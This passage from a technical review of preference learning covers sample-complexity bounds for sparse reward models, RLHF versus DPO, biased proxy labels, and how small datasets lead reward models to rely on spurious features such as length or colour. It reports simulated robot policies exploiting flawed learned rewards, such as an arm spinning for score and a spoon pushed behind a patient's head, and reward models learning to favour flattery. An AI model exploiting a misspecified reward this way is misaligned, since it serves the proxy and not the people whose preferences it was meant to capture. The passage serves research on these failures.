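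Correlated features produce a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the true weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for length, and the model has learned 0.5 for each. If the differences in accuracy and length have a correlation of 0.9, the average squared error is 0.05, while the average squared true gap is 1. On a set of pairs where the correlation is −0.9, the same weights give an average squared error of 0.95. A guarantee of small error on the first set therefore doesn't rule out a model that puts half its weight on length.

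The second part of the fast-rate theorem would exclude this. Under the restricted eigenvalue condition, it bounds the sum of the squared errors in the weights at the same rate of k·log d / n. The true weight of a spurious feature is zero, so the square of its learned weight cannot exceed the bound. With enough data, no listed spurious feature could keep a large weight, whatever responses the model later scored. But the condition fails when differences in a spurious feature and differences in a core feature have a correlation above 0.5, which is when the bound would be most useful.

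Many small spurious weights can also add up. Under the proof's bound, the absolute weights outside the k core features can sum to as much as 3√k times the length of the weight error. If k is 20 and that length is 0.1, the sum could reach 1.3. At that limit, a response that moved each non-core feature one unit in the rewarded direction would gain 1.3 points of false reward.

These guarantees don't help if the labels are wrong, because θ* is the reward that generates the annotators' choices. If annotators choose flattering responses, a sparse method still learns to reward flattery, but from fewer comparisons.

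The theory also does not cover cases where a core feature is missing from the list, and the reward model may then use length as a proxy for it. The features are whatever the language model's last layer contains, and no theorem ensures that the true reward is linear in them.

Sparsity also depends on how the features are represented. People may care about only three things, but each might be spread over hundreds of coordinates in the last layer of Llama. The true weights would then be dense even though the preferences were simple. The error bounds also do not show whether the features that L1 regularisation keeps are core features.

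A related line of theory asks when a reward model will put responses in the right order, which is often what matters in practice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that, for any margin m, the share of pairs in the right order is at least

(share of pairs with a true gap of at least m) − C / (m² · connectivity).

C grows with the complexity of the reward model and shrinks with more data. Connectivity is roughly how well the comparisons link the responses to one another. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) explains the trade-off: pairs with large margins tolerate larger estimation errors, and better connectivity makes those errors smaller. But the bound's share of correctly ordered pairs is again calculated over the kind of pairs that people compared.

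### From the reward model to the policy

Yao and colleagues leave the quality of policies trained on sparse reward models to future work. An accurate reward model does not guarantee a good policy. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites experiments by McKinney and colleagues in which some learned reward models failed to train new agents from scratch.

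*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem by comparing two-stage RLHF with DPO. If a single linear formula applies to whole responses, the reward model and the DPO policy have the same optimal weights, and sparsity helps both equally. The two methods differ when the policy generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

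A reward model only has to score the finished response, but a DPO policy also has to choose a good first token, whose value depends partly on what is likely to follow it. The policy's weights for the first token must therefore represent the token's own reward plus the expected value of the continuation, which depends on the reference policy. That expected value may involve all d features even when the reward involves only k.

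Shi and colleagues prove this for a constructed two-token task. They design the features so that the value of the continuation adds dense weights to the sparse ones, and they fix the second token's weights at their correct values. An L0-constrained reward model then has an error of order k·log d / n, and an L1-regularised one has the slow rate. For DPO, no estimator can achieve an error below order d/n once n is well above d². The theorem does not extend directly to three or more tokens, although Shi and colleagues argue that the same intuition applies.

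They also bound how far the resulting policies fall short of the best possible value, measured as true reward minus the KL penalty. For RLHF with the L0-constrained reward model, the shortfall is at most of order

√(k·log d / n) · √d.

With 2,048 features, √d is about 45. The factor appears to come from the assumption that the feature vectors have bounded length and vary evenly in all d directions. Each direction then accounts for only about 1/d of the variation, so a sizeable weight error along one direction barely affects the scores of the compared pairs. But a policy may favour responses that differ mainly in that direction. Keeping the shortfall below a fixed level requires comparisons in proportion to d·k·log d, so sparsity removes the dependence on d for the reward model but not for the policy. This is an upper bound, and the actual loss could be smaller. DPO's corresponding bound is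 higher, at √(d/n) · √d.

To check this experimentally, Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels separately which response is better and which is safer. On both kinds of label, the explicit reward model outperformed the reward implied by DPO as the number of pairs fell. This supports the claim that reward models need less data, but it does not isolate sparsity as the reason. Their argument that real rewards are sparse relies partly on the 4.2% to 7.5% of weights kept in the earlier experiments, and those percentages depend on λ.

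The advantage can also reverse. Shi and colleagues prove that if the reward model cannot represent the true reward but the policy can represent the optimal behaviour, DPO finds the best policy with unlimited data and RLHF may not. In their experiment on this case, they trained only the reward model's last block and linear head, and DPO did better. A reward model restricted to a fixed list of features could fail in the same way if the list omits a feature that matters.

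### When biased labels can help

Another way to reduce the number of expert labels needed is to add many cheap ones, though these may reflect a different reward, such as a preference for long answers. Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) study when cheap labels still help in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* Even with unlimited cheap labels, a model can learn only the cheap labellers' policy, so some expert data is essential. Simply mixing the two kinds of data does not work either, because the more numerous cheap labels dominate.

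The 2024 preprint by Zhu and colleagues gives four sufficient conditions. In their example, an experienced doctor represents the true policy and a student doctor represents the proxy.

- *Shared level sets*: the student gives two patients the same distribution of advice exactly when the expert does. Both doctors sort patients into the same groups, even if they advise those groups differently.
- *Image inclusion*: every distribution of advice that the expert would give to some patient is one that the student gives to some patient, perhaps the wrong one.
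- *Low-dimensional encoding*: a small number D of coordinates can describe all the distributions of advice that the student gives.
- *Lipschitz continuity*: if the student treats two patients almost alike, the expert does not treat them very differently.

Under these conditions, the expert's policy equals the student's policy with a small "adapter" inserted that changes which advice groups of patients receive. The cheap labels can teach the model how to group prompts and how to write the responses. Developers then freeze those parts and use the expert labels to train only the adapter. In the bounds, the number of expert labels grows exponentially with D, instead of with the much larger dimension of a general text embedding. The calculation assumes that the first stage has recovered its components perfectly, and the preprint has no experiments. In slides for the 2025 conference, Zhu and colleagues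 list three conditions and do not include shared level sets as a separate requirement.

The conditions allow some kinds of bias and exclude others. Suppose the expert orders a blood test for patients with morning headaches, while the student blames stress and prescribes painkillers. An adapter can correct this mistake if the student treats morning headaches as a distinct group and orders blood tests for some other group. But if the student gives the same advice for every headache, the student's choices don't distinguish morning headaches from others, and the model would have to learn that distinction from the expert labels alone.

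A general preference for length is harder to correct. If cheap labellers favour long answers to every prompt, their policy never produces the mostly short answers that an expert might want for simple questions. Image inclusion then fails, and reassigning prompts among the existing kinds of answer cannot supply the missing one. Zhu and colleagues also doubt that ordinary crowd workers, a common source of cheap labels, would meet the grouping and continuity conditions in a field such as medicine.

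## How small datasets select the wrong features

A reward model with 2,048 features trained on a few hundred preference pairs has more weights than comparisons to fit them. Some irrelevant features will match the labels by chance. Others will match because they appeared with a core feature in every pair the annotators saw. Even when the pairs do distinguish two features, training may give weight to the wrong one early and stop before correcting the error.

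### Matches by luck

If a feature has nothing to do with people's choices, its correlation with the labels in a sample of n pairs will still be around 1/√n in size, or 0.03 for 1,000 pairs. One such feature would do little harm. With d of them, all independent, the expected number with correlations larger than t/√n is at most about d·e^(−t²/2). This drops to one when t = √(2·ln d), so the largest chance correlation is roughly

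√(2·ln d / n).

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, call this the maximum spurious correlation and work out its distribution. For independent features, n times its square is about 2·ln d − ln(ln d), plus a random amount that does not grow with d. The simple formula therefore runs slightly high. With 2,048 features, the numbers are:

| Preference pairs | Largest correlation, simple formula | Median from the limiting distribution | Sum of all squared correlations (d/n) |
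|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 20.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

Suppose a core feature has a true correlation of 0.1 with the labels. With 100 pairs, some irrelevant feature will almost certainly correlate more strongly by chance. With 1,000 pairs, the strongest chance correlation is about equal to the core feature's, and with 10,000 it is much weaker.

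The last column matters because a reward model can combine features. An irrelevant feature's squared correlation with the labels averages about 1/n, so the sum over d such features is about d/n. At 10,000 pairs, an ordinary linear regression on 2,048 irrelevant features would explain about 20% of the variation in the labels, although no single feature explains more than a fraction of a percent. Once there are more features than pairs, some set of weights will generally reproduce any labels exactly, even random ones.

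Restricting the model to a few features helps less than one might expect, because training can still select the few that best fit the data by chance. At 1,000 pairs, the 20 of 2,048 irrelevant features that best match the labels have a combined correlation of nearly 0.4 with them, more than three times that of the best single feature. Using real genetic data, Fan and colleagues tried to predict the activity of one gene in 90 people from 47,292 other measurements. The lasso selected 25 of these, and a regression on the 25 gave predictions with a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. If the measurements were independent of one another, the 25 irrelevant ones that best matched by chance would also reach about 0.9.

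Gene measurements are correlated, and so are the features in a language model's last layer. Correlated features have fewer independent chances to fit the data by luck, so the single-feature figures in the table are towards the high end for a real reward model. Fan and colleagues account for this by simulating noise with the same correlations as the actual features. They count a fit as better than luck only if it beats the 90th or 95th percentile of fits from the best combination of the same number of noise features.

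### Features that agree on every pair

Chance correlations shrink as pairs accumulate. A different problem arises when two features agree on every pair, as in these four comparisons:

| Pair | Accuracy, A − B | Length, A − B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | A |
| 3 | −1 | −2 | B |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | B |

The reward gap in each pair is the accuracy difference times (accuracy weight + 2 × length weight). As in the earlier single-pair example, very different weights fit equally well. An accuracy weight of 2 and a length weight of 0 give the same reward gaps as an accuracy weight of 0 and a length weight of 1. But the two settings give opposite rankings on a new pair in which A is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter.

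Gradient descent still arrives at one set of weights, but for a reason unrelated to response quality. Every gradient on these pairs is a multiple of (1, 2), so a model that starts from zero always has a length weight twice as large as its accuracy weight. With weights of (0.4, 0.8), length supplies 80% of the reward gap in each of these pairs, and the model scores the longer, less accurate response in the new pair higher. If the developer had measured length in units twice as large, the two weights would have been equal, and the model would have scored the more accurate response in the new pair higher.

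A single pair in which the two features disagree would show which one predicts the preference, but small datasets often lack such a pair. If 1% of the pairs a developer might collect are of this kind, a sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain a few, though they may not change the model's weights enough. If developers never collect such pairs, the ambiguity remains at any sample size.

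Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, deliberately created this situation. In a simulator, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes, one red and one blue. In each training task the larger cube always had the same colour, so colour identified the larger cube in every pair. They tested the reward models on pairs with the colours swapped. The models received either camera images or a numerical description of the scene.

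| Task | Images, same colours | Images, swapped | Numerical, same colours | Numerical, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% | 16.7% | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Push | 100% | 61.0% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Place | 98.0% | 46.0% | 100% | 83.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 5.3% | 100% | 86.7% |

When the colours were swapped, a model that used only size would stay just as accurate, while one that used only colour would get every pair wrong. The image model for the pulling task performed almost like the colour-only model, and the numerical model for pushing performed almost like the size-only one. Both were 100% accurate on pairs with the original colours. The labels were equally ambiguous throughout, so something else determined which feature the models relied on, and the form of the input evidently mattered a great deal.

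### Simple features first

Length had an advantage in the four-pair example because of its larger scale, and scale can give it an advantage even when the data separate the features. Suppose length differences are still twice as large as accuracy differences, but their correlation is only 0.5 and true reward depends on accuracy alone. Let gradient descent fit the true reward gaps by least squares, starting from zero weights and with unlimited data. The table shows how much each feature contributes to a typical reward gap during training, calculated as its weight times the typical size of its differences. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

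| Training time | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Length has more influence than accuracy at first. Its influence peaks around time 0.5, then fades as accuracy accounts for more of the preferences that length had explained. If training stopped at the peak, length would have about as much influence as accuracy. Developers often train a reward model for only one pass over the data to limit overfitting, so a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps.

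Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a related result for neural networks that classify examples into two classes. Each example has a core part and a spurious part, and the spurious part agrees with the label in a share α of the examples. The theorem's condition is

(strength of spurious feature) × (2α − 1) > (strength of core feature).

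If the two classes are equally common, 2α − 1 is the correlation between the spurious attribute and the label. With 95% agreement, the correlation is 0.9, so the spurious feature needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature. With 75% agreement, it has to be twice as strong, and with 50% agreement, no strength is enough. The linear example above meets the same kind of condition if strength means the average squared difference, since 4 × 0.5 is greater than 1.

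When the condition holds, the network's expected output is, for a period at the start of training, right for examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label and wrong for the rest. In a preference dataset where the spurious feature is length, it would be wrong for the pairs in which the shorter response was better.

The theorem does not determine how long that period lasts or where training ends up. Fazla and Hashemi leave "strength" as an unspecified non-negative quantity, so checking the condition on a real dataset would first require choosing a way to measure it. They also assume a very wide network whose internal features barely change during training, and data made of noise plus one dominant direction for each part. Their experiment uses a standard image network and Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which land birds mostly appear on land and water birds on water. The network's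 response to the background alone settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone. Reward models fit the same kind of loss to feature differences, so a similar effect is plausible in them, but the theorem does not cover them.

A second account of simplicity treats learning as compression. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) models a learner that minimises the bits needed to describe its rule plus the bits needed to describe the labels given the rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the shortcut "the longer response wins" is right for 90% of pairs, while a rule based on accuracy is always right but takes 500 more bits to describe. Correcting the shortcut's mistakes takes 0.47 bits per pair, so the learner selects the shortcut until it has about 1,070 pairs. If the shortcut is right on every pair, there are no mistakes to correct and the learner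 never switches.

The same theory predicts that extra data can sometimes hurt. With enough pairs, a complicated but unreliable cue may also become worth its description length. In that case, Marty and colleagues expect limiting the data to make the learner more robust.

It is less certain that training favours simplicity as such. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, cites evidence that networks learn the averages of each class first, then the correlations between inputs, and only later more complex statistics. It adds that the real bias could be towards patterns that are frequent in the data, if frequent patterns also tend to be simple. The distinction matters for reward models because collecting more pairs that contradict a shortcut directly addresses a bias towards frequency, but might do less against a preference for simple rules.

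### Tien and colleagues' robots

Most of this literature starts from an experiment that predates the theory. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of how learned rewards go wrong in this way. It used simulated robots, for which the true reward is known exactly. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoon of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

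For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward and recorded it with different proportions of its actions replaced by random ones, from none to all. They compared every pair of recordings and labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They then trained a small neural network on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward, and trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps. The test pairs came from 60 separate recordings. The table gives results for the smallest and largest datasets. Figures in brackets are for a policy trained on the true reward.

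| Task | Pairs | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 780 | 95.5% | 93.9% | −13.3 (−5.6) | 4.0% (82.7%) |
| Reacher | 52,326 | 95.4% | 96.6% | −42.7 (−5.6) | 10.0% (82.7%) |
| Feeding | 780 | 97.6% | 89.1% | −153.0 (128.9) | 5.7% (99.0%) |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 98.7% | 97.6% | −27.4 (128.9) | 60.3% (99.0%) |
| Itch Scratching | 780 | 97.4% | 86.9% | −56.6 (248.4) | 0.0% (97.0%) |
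| Itch Scratching | 52,326 | 95.4% | 92.8% | −47.2 (248.4) | 1.3% (97.0%) |

In Reacher, the reward model trained on more data was more accurate on the test pairs, but the policy trained with that model had a much worse true return. With the largest datasets, the learned rewards all scored the failed policies higher than the good ones (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher), so weak policy training does not explain the failures.

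The number of pairs makes the datasets look larger than they are. Tien and colleagues compared each recording with all the others, so the 52,326 pairs come from 324 recordings and the 780 pairs from 40. A feature that happens to correlate with success in the 40 recordings will also do so across most of the 780 pairs.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. High angular velocity correlated slightly with high reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight, and the policy could still get a large score by spinning fast enough. Angular velocity was one of several distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed the distractors a few at a time, performance in Reacher improved almost in proportion to the number removed, and it improved drastically once they had removed them all.

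Removing distractors did not help in the Feeding task, because the main error there involved a core feature. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted reward about as well as the absolute distance. The reward model learned the signed version, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Tien and colleagues varied several other conditions:

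- *Label noise.* They simulated four kinds of imperfect annotator, such as one who picks the wrong recording 10% of the time and one who follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the better recording. Test accuracy stayed high while the resulting policies got much worse. The Bradley-Terry annotator mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, and with this annotator more pairs seemed to make the outcome worse.
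- *Missing core features.* In a version of Feeding where the reward model could observe all the core features, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without the information about where the food was, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth and spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the missing information harmed only the learning of the reward.
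- *Complicated core features.* A proper scratch depends on contact, force and movement since the last contact. The reward model had all of these as inputs and still could not learn the combination, even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels and no distractors. Performance rose sharply once they added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.
- *Network size.* In one comparison, a larger reward network was closer to the true reward on the recordings than a smaller one, and further from it on the states that the trained policy visited.

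Tien and colleagues suspect that training favours simple rules, and the scratching result fits that idea. But they did not test the order in which the network learned its features, so the link is a guess.

In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the reward model's error does look like a result of too little data. The task uses a simulated running animal, and its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With 780 pairs, the learned reward was higher for a poor policy than for the expert. With 7,140 pairs it was about equal for the two, and with 52,326 it was clearly higher for the expert. The trained policy still did badly, but this time because of the policy training itself.

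Later studies mostly confirm the main finding and show that luck also affects the outcome. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, designed six small grid-world tasks with a planted spurious feature. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. Successful agents in the recordings walk to the goal and stop, so still water is correlated with success, even though the water would settle wherever the agent stopped. Chen and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds, and the methods differed mainly in how many runs rewarded the spurious goal. In a task with lava to avoid, the standard method's average return was 8.7, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Tien and colleagues reported averages over three seeds, which cannot show whether a middling result came from mediocre rewards in every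 run or a mix of good and terrible ones.

In Hwang and colleagues' cube experiment, size and colour were perfectly correlated and the labels contained no errors, so it isolates the effect of correlated features, which the earlier robot experiments mixed with other causes. Raising the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task barely helped their standard models. All of these studies used simulated environments and labels computed from a known reward. The closest language experiment, by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, used correlated truthfulness and instruction-following scores and found much milder damage.

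### What a held-out test can detect

A held-out test is good at detecting features that matched the training labels by chance, because they should match new labels no more often than chance. A reward model that fitted coin flips perfectly will score about 50% on fresh pairs. In Tien and colleagues' Itch Scratching results, accuracy was 10.5 percentage points lower on the test pairs than on the training pairs when the dataset had 780 pairs, and 2.6 points lower when it had 52,326. The extra data removed most of the overfitting, but success rose only from 0% to 1.3%, so overfitting was evidently not the main problem with the reward. In Feeding, the gap narrowed from 8.5 points to 1.1 and success rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, which suggests that chance errors mattered more there.

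The test pairs have to use responses that don't appear in the training pairs. Otherwise, a feature that matched the preferences by chance in training can also match them in the test. A random split of pairs taken from a few hundred responses would have this flaw, and Tien and colleagues avoided it by splitting the recordings instead. If a developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the best test score, that score is also partly due to chance.

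A held-out test can't detect ambiguity in the training pairs if the test pairs come from the same source. The image model for the pulling task scored 100% on held-out pairs and 5.3% once the colours changed. If a few pairs do separate the features, the error lowers the test score only in proportion to their share of the test set. Suppose length and accuracy disagree in 1% of pairs, and annotators pick the more accurate response 70% of the time. A reward model that follows accuracy will agree with 70% of the labels. One that follows length will agree with 69.6%, because its agreement falls to 30% on only that 1% of pairs. With 1,000 test pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, too large to detect the 0.4-point difference reliably. Scoring the conflicting pairs separately would show the difference, but there would be only about ten of them, and someone would have to know which feature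 to look for.

Tuning a model for held-out accuracy can even increase its reliance on a spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied linear regression with a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights, in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*. They measured spurious reliance by swapping an example's core features for unrelated ones and checking whether the prediction still followed the original label. With no penalty and more examples than features, this reliance is zero on average. As λ rises from zero, held-out error falls at first and spurious reliance grows. They proved that the λ with the lowest held-out error lies in a range where spurious reliance is positive and still increasing.

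This happens because a penalty shrinks the weight on accuracy below its true value. Length can then make up for part of the lost weight, provided that long answers in the test data also tend to be accurate. The proof assumes normally distributed data, uncorrelated core features, and enough examples relative to the number of features. Bombari and Mondelli also show that a very wide network with random, fixed inner layers behaves like a regression with a positive penalty, even when the developer sets λ to zero. In their experiments, ordinary two-layer networks with almost no penalty still relied on colour to recognise digits.

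Small differences in held-out accuracy are therefore a poor basis for choosing between reward models. In Tien and colleagues' experiments with noisy labels, some models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had an accuracy of 98.5%.

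## Why more data of the same kind may not help

Chance matches between features and labels fade as comparisons accumulate, and a core feature that training picks up slowly will catch up if training goes on long enough. Moya and colleagues argue that neither more data nor longer training removes all the weight on spurious features, and they prove that DPO will usually leave some even with unlimited data. If the correlations change after training, part of the resulting error will remain however many more comparisons the developer collects from the same source. This result depends on its premises and has an important exception.

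### The argument for lasting spurious weight

The first premise is that the policy is log-linear, π(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x, y)), and that training can change the weights θ but not the features φ. Let w be θ minus the reference policy's weights, and let Δ be the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The DPO loss for a pair is then −log σ(β·w·Δ), which is logistic regression again. Fitting a linear reward model is the special case where β = 1 and the reference weights are zero, so the argument also applies to reward models.

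The second premise is that the margins β·w·Δ are small, so that σ(z) is close to ½ + z/4. This approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by 0.12 at a margin of 2. It therefore suits a policy that has not moved far from its reference, but not a reward model that assigns 95% probability to its choices.

The third premise is unlimited data, which makes two averages sufficient to describe the dataset. One is μ, the average of Δ, which measures how far preferred responses exceed rejected ones on each feature. The other is the matrix Σ, the average of ΔΔᵀ. Its diagonal holds the mean squared difference in each feature, and its other entries measure how the differences in two features go together. The gradient of the average loss is

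−(β/2)·μ + (β²/4)·Σw.

Training moves against this gradient. At the start w is zero, so only the first part counts, and any spurious feature that is more common among preferred responses gains weight at the very first step. The second part grows with the weights and pushes back. The two parts balance when

Σw = (2/β)·μ.

This equation has exactly one solution if no feature difference is a linear combination of the others, which is the fourth premise.

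With two features, the solution is easy to write out. Suppose differences in accuracy and in length each have a mean square of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Then

length weight = (2/β) · (μ_length − ρ·μ_accuracy) / (1 − ρ²).

The two terms in the first bracket are the two channels that Moya and colleagues describe. The first, which they call mean bias, increases the weight on length because preferred responses are longer on average. The second, leakage, changes that weight through the correlation between length and accuracy. In the table below, β is 1, ρ is 0.5, and preferred responses score 0.2 higher on accuracy.

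| Average lead of preferred responses in length | Accuracy weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The paper describes weight leaking from core features into spurious ones, but it is easy to miss that the leakage has a minus sign. In the first row, preferred responses are more accurate and accurate responses tend to be long, yet preferred responses are not longer than the rest. The fitted model accounts for this by giving length a negative weight.

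According to the first theorem, the spurious weights are "generically" nonzero if a spurious feature has a nonzero average lead or correlates with a core feature. Moya and colleagues explain in an appendix that "generically" means the exceptions have measure zero among all possible problems. In the table, a lead of exactly 0.1 removes the length weight, while a lead of 0.11 would leave a small one. If μ and Σ could take any values independently of each other, an exact cancellation would have probability zero.

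### When the two channels cancel

In preference data, μ and Σ are not independent, because people's choices determine μ. Suppose those choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with true weights θ* that are zero for every spurious feature, and that the order in which people see the two responses has no effect. Take a pair whose features differ by D = φ(A) − φ(B). Response A wins with probability σ(θ*·D), in which case Δ is D, and otherwise Δ is −D. The average of Δ for this pair is therefore (2σ(θ*·D) − 1)·D, which for small margins is about ½(θ*·D)·D. Averaging over all pairs gives

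μ = Σθ*/2.

Putting this into the balance equation gives Σw = Σθ*/β, so w = θ*/β. The spurious weights are zero, and the policy's implied reward, βw, equals the true reward. The middle row of the table shows this case. Preferred responses are longer by 0.1 on average, which is exactly what their 0.2 lead in accuracy and the correlation of 0.5 would produce, so mean bias and leakage cancel.

This result doesn't depend on the small-margin approximation. When βw = θ*, labels for A and labels for B move the weights in opposite directions, and their effects cancel on average for every pair, as they did for the 71% and 29% of labels in the first worked example. Unlimited labels of this kind therefore leave no weight on length, as long as length and accuracy are not perfectly correlated.

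The theorem is correct, but its exception includes both the standard model of preference data and the case that Moya and colleagues set up. They take the true weights on spurious features to be zero and define their objective over data generated from the true weights. They point out that their theory does not require Bradley-Terry labels. The cancellation does not occur with some other kinds of label.

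More data of the same kind helps in the exceptional case, but slowly if the correlation is strong. With small margins and differences of unit variance, the standard error of the length weight is about 2/√(n(1 − ρ²)). For ρ = 0.9, that is 0.15 with 1,000 pairs and 0.015 with 100,000. If the features were uncorrelated, about a fifth as many pairs would give the same precision.

How the simulated labels arose therefore determines what the paper's linear experiments can show. In the main ones, with five core and five spurious features, the simulated annotators' choices depended on all ten features. A model that gives weight to the spurious features has then learned what the annotators actually preferred, which contradicts the assumption that those features leave preferences unchanged. A further set of runs compared three ways of generating the data:

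- *No annotator.* The experimenters drew Δ directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean. Here μ and Σ really are free of each other, and the spurious weight approached the predicted value. Real data could look like this if a developer paired a strong model's responses with a weak model's and marked the strong ones as preferred without asking anyone.
- *Annotators who use all the features.* The features were independent, and the model acquired spurious weight because the annotators had it.
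- *Annotators who use only core features, which correlate with the spurious ones.* The spurious weight rose, drifted downwards, and ended above the value that the formula gives.

Moya and colleagues attribute the last result to margins that had grown too large for the approximation, but unfinished training would produce the same pattern. The run had 15,000 steps of size 0.005 with β = 0.5, or 4.7 units of training time on the scale of the earlier least-squares example. If ρ were 0.75 and the differences had unit variance, then under the small-margin equations the spurious weight would peak at 31% of the true core weight and be at about 15% when the run ended, still falling toward zero.

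In another linear experiment, the labels depended only on core features, the correlation between core and spurious features was 0.75, and the training sets ranged from 200 to 50,000 pairs. When the correlation was reversed at test time, accuracy levelled off just below chance, although the calculation above predicts that the reversal would hardly change it. The fit used a small ridge penalty and a cap on the overall size of the weights, either of which could leave some weight on the spurious features. But if each spurious feature correlated with one core feature, the model would still rank about 73% of the reversed pairs correctly under even the tightest possible cap. The paper does not explain the gap, so this experiment is weak evidence that spurious weight persists when annotators judge only core features.

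An appendix on reward models uses a simpler design, with three comparisons between five items. In the only comparison where the second core feature changes, the spurious feature changes by the same amount. This is the earlier problem of features that agree on every pair, so the fourth premise fails. Gradient descent starting from zero would split the true weight of 0.1 evenly between the two features.

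### What leaves a lasting weight

Weight on a spurious feature can persist for more specific reasons than a general mismatch between μ and Σ. In the table's example, a core feature and a spurious feature each have unit variance, their correlation is 0.9, and true value equals the core feature. The table shows what a least-squares fit to true value learns from unlimited data. When margins are small, the preference loss gives the same weights, except for their scale and the exact effect of a penalty. The last two columns give the correlation between predicted and true value on the training distribution and after the correlation between the two features changes to −0.9.

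| Condition | Core weight | Spurious weight | Training | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact features, no penalty | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge penalty of 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Core feature read with noise variance 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Core feature read with noise variance 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| Core feature read with noise variance 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.92 | −0.82 |

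The penalty leaves some weight on spurious features, as in Bombari and Mondelli's regressions. The damage here is slight and disappears if the developer reduces the penalty as the dataset grows.

Noise in the core feature is much more harmful. A reward model's internal representation of accuracy is imperfect, while its representation of length is almost exact. An annotator who checks the facts knows more about accuracy than the model represents, so length helps the model predict the annotator's choice. With a noise variance of 0.25, predictions from the noisy core feature alone would have a 0.89 correlation with true value, both before and after the reversal. Adding the spurious feature raises the correlation to 0.94 in training and lowers it to −0.09 after the reversal. A developer who looked only at data from the training distribution would conclude that the spurious feature had improved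 the model.

More comparisons don't remove noise in the reward model's representation of each response. They do average out errors in the labels, because the next annotator may err in the other direction. But when the model represents accuracy unreliably, extra pairs only give a more precise estimate of how much length adds to that representation in predicting preferences. A better representation of accuracy would help, as would pairs in which the longer response is less accurate.

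A missing core feature is the extreme case of a noisy one. Suppose true value is the sum of two independent core features, accuracy and completeness, but the representation contains only accuracy. Length has a correlation of 0.6 with completeness and none with accuracy. With unlimited data, the model gives length a weight of 0.6, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.82 with true value. If the link between length and completeness reverses, the correlation drops to 0.39, compared with 0.71 for a model that uses accuracy alone. Something similar may have happened to Tien and colleagues' feeding robot when its reward model could not observe where the food was.

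Annotators may also respond to the spurious feature, as in the earlier case of flattery. If their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.3 on length, a reward model fitted to unlimited data from them will still give length a weight of 0.3.

Finally, correct labels from annotators who look only at core features can still leave spurious weight if the labels do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, and the preferred and rejected responses differ as follows:

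| Share of pairs | Accuracy, preferred − rejected | Length, preferred − rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | −1 |

Accuracy predicts every label correctly and length gets 10% of them wrong, yet the balance equation gives length the larger weight, 0.39 compared with 0.29 for accuracy (both times 2/β). The annotators are as certain about an accuracy gap of 1 as about a gap of 3, but a linear reward based on accuracy alone would give the second a margin three times as large. Adding length raises the margin on pairs with the smaller gap. Under the full logistic loss, with unlimited data and training, the weights keep growing and their ratio approaches one to one, so length keeps its influence.

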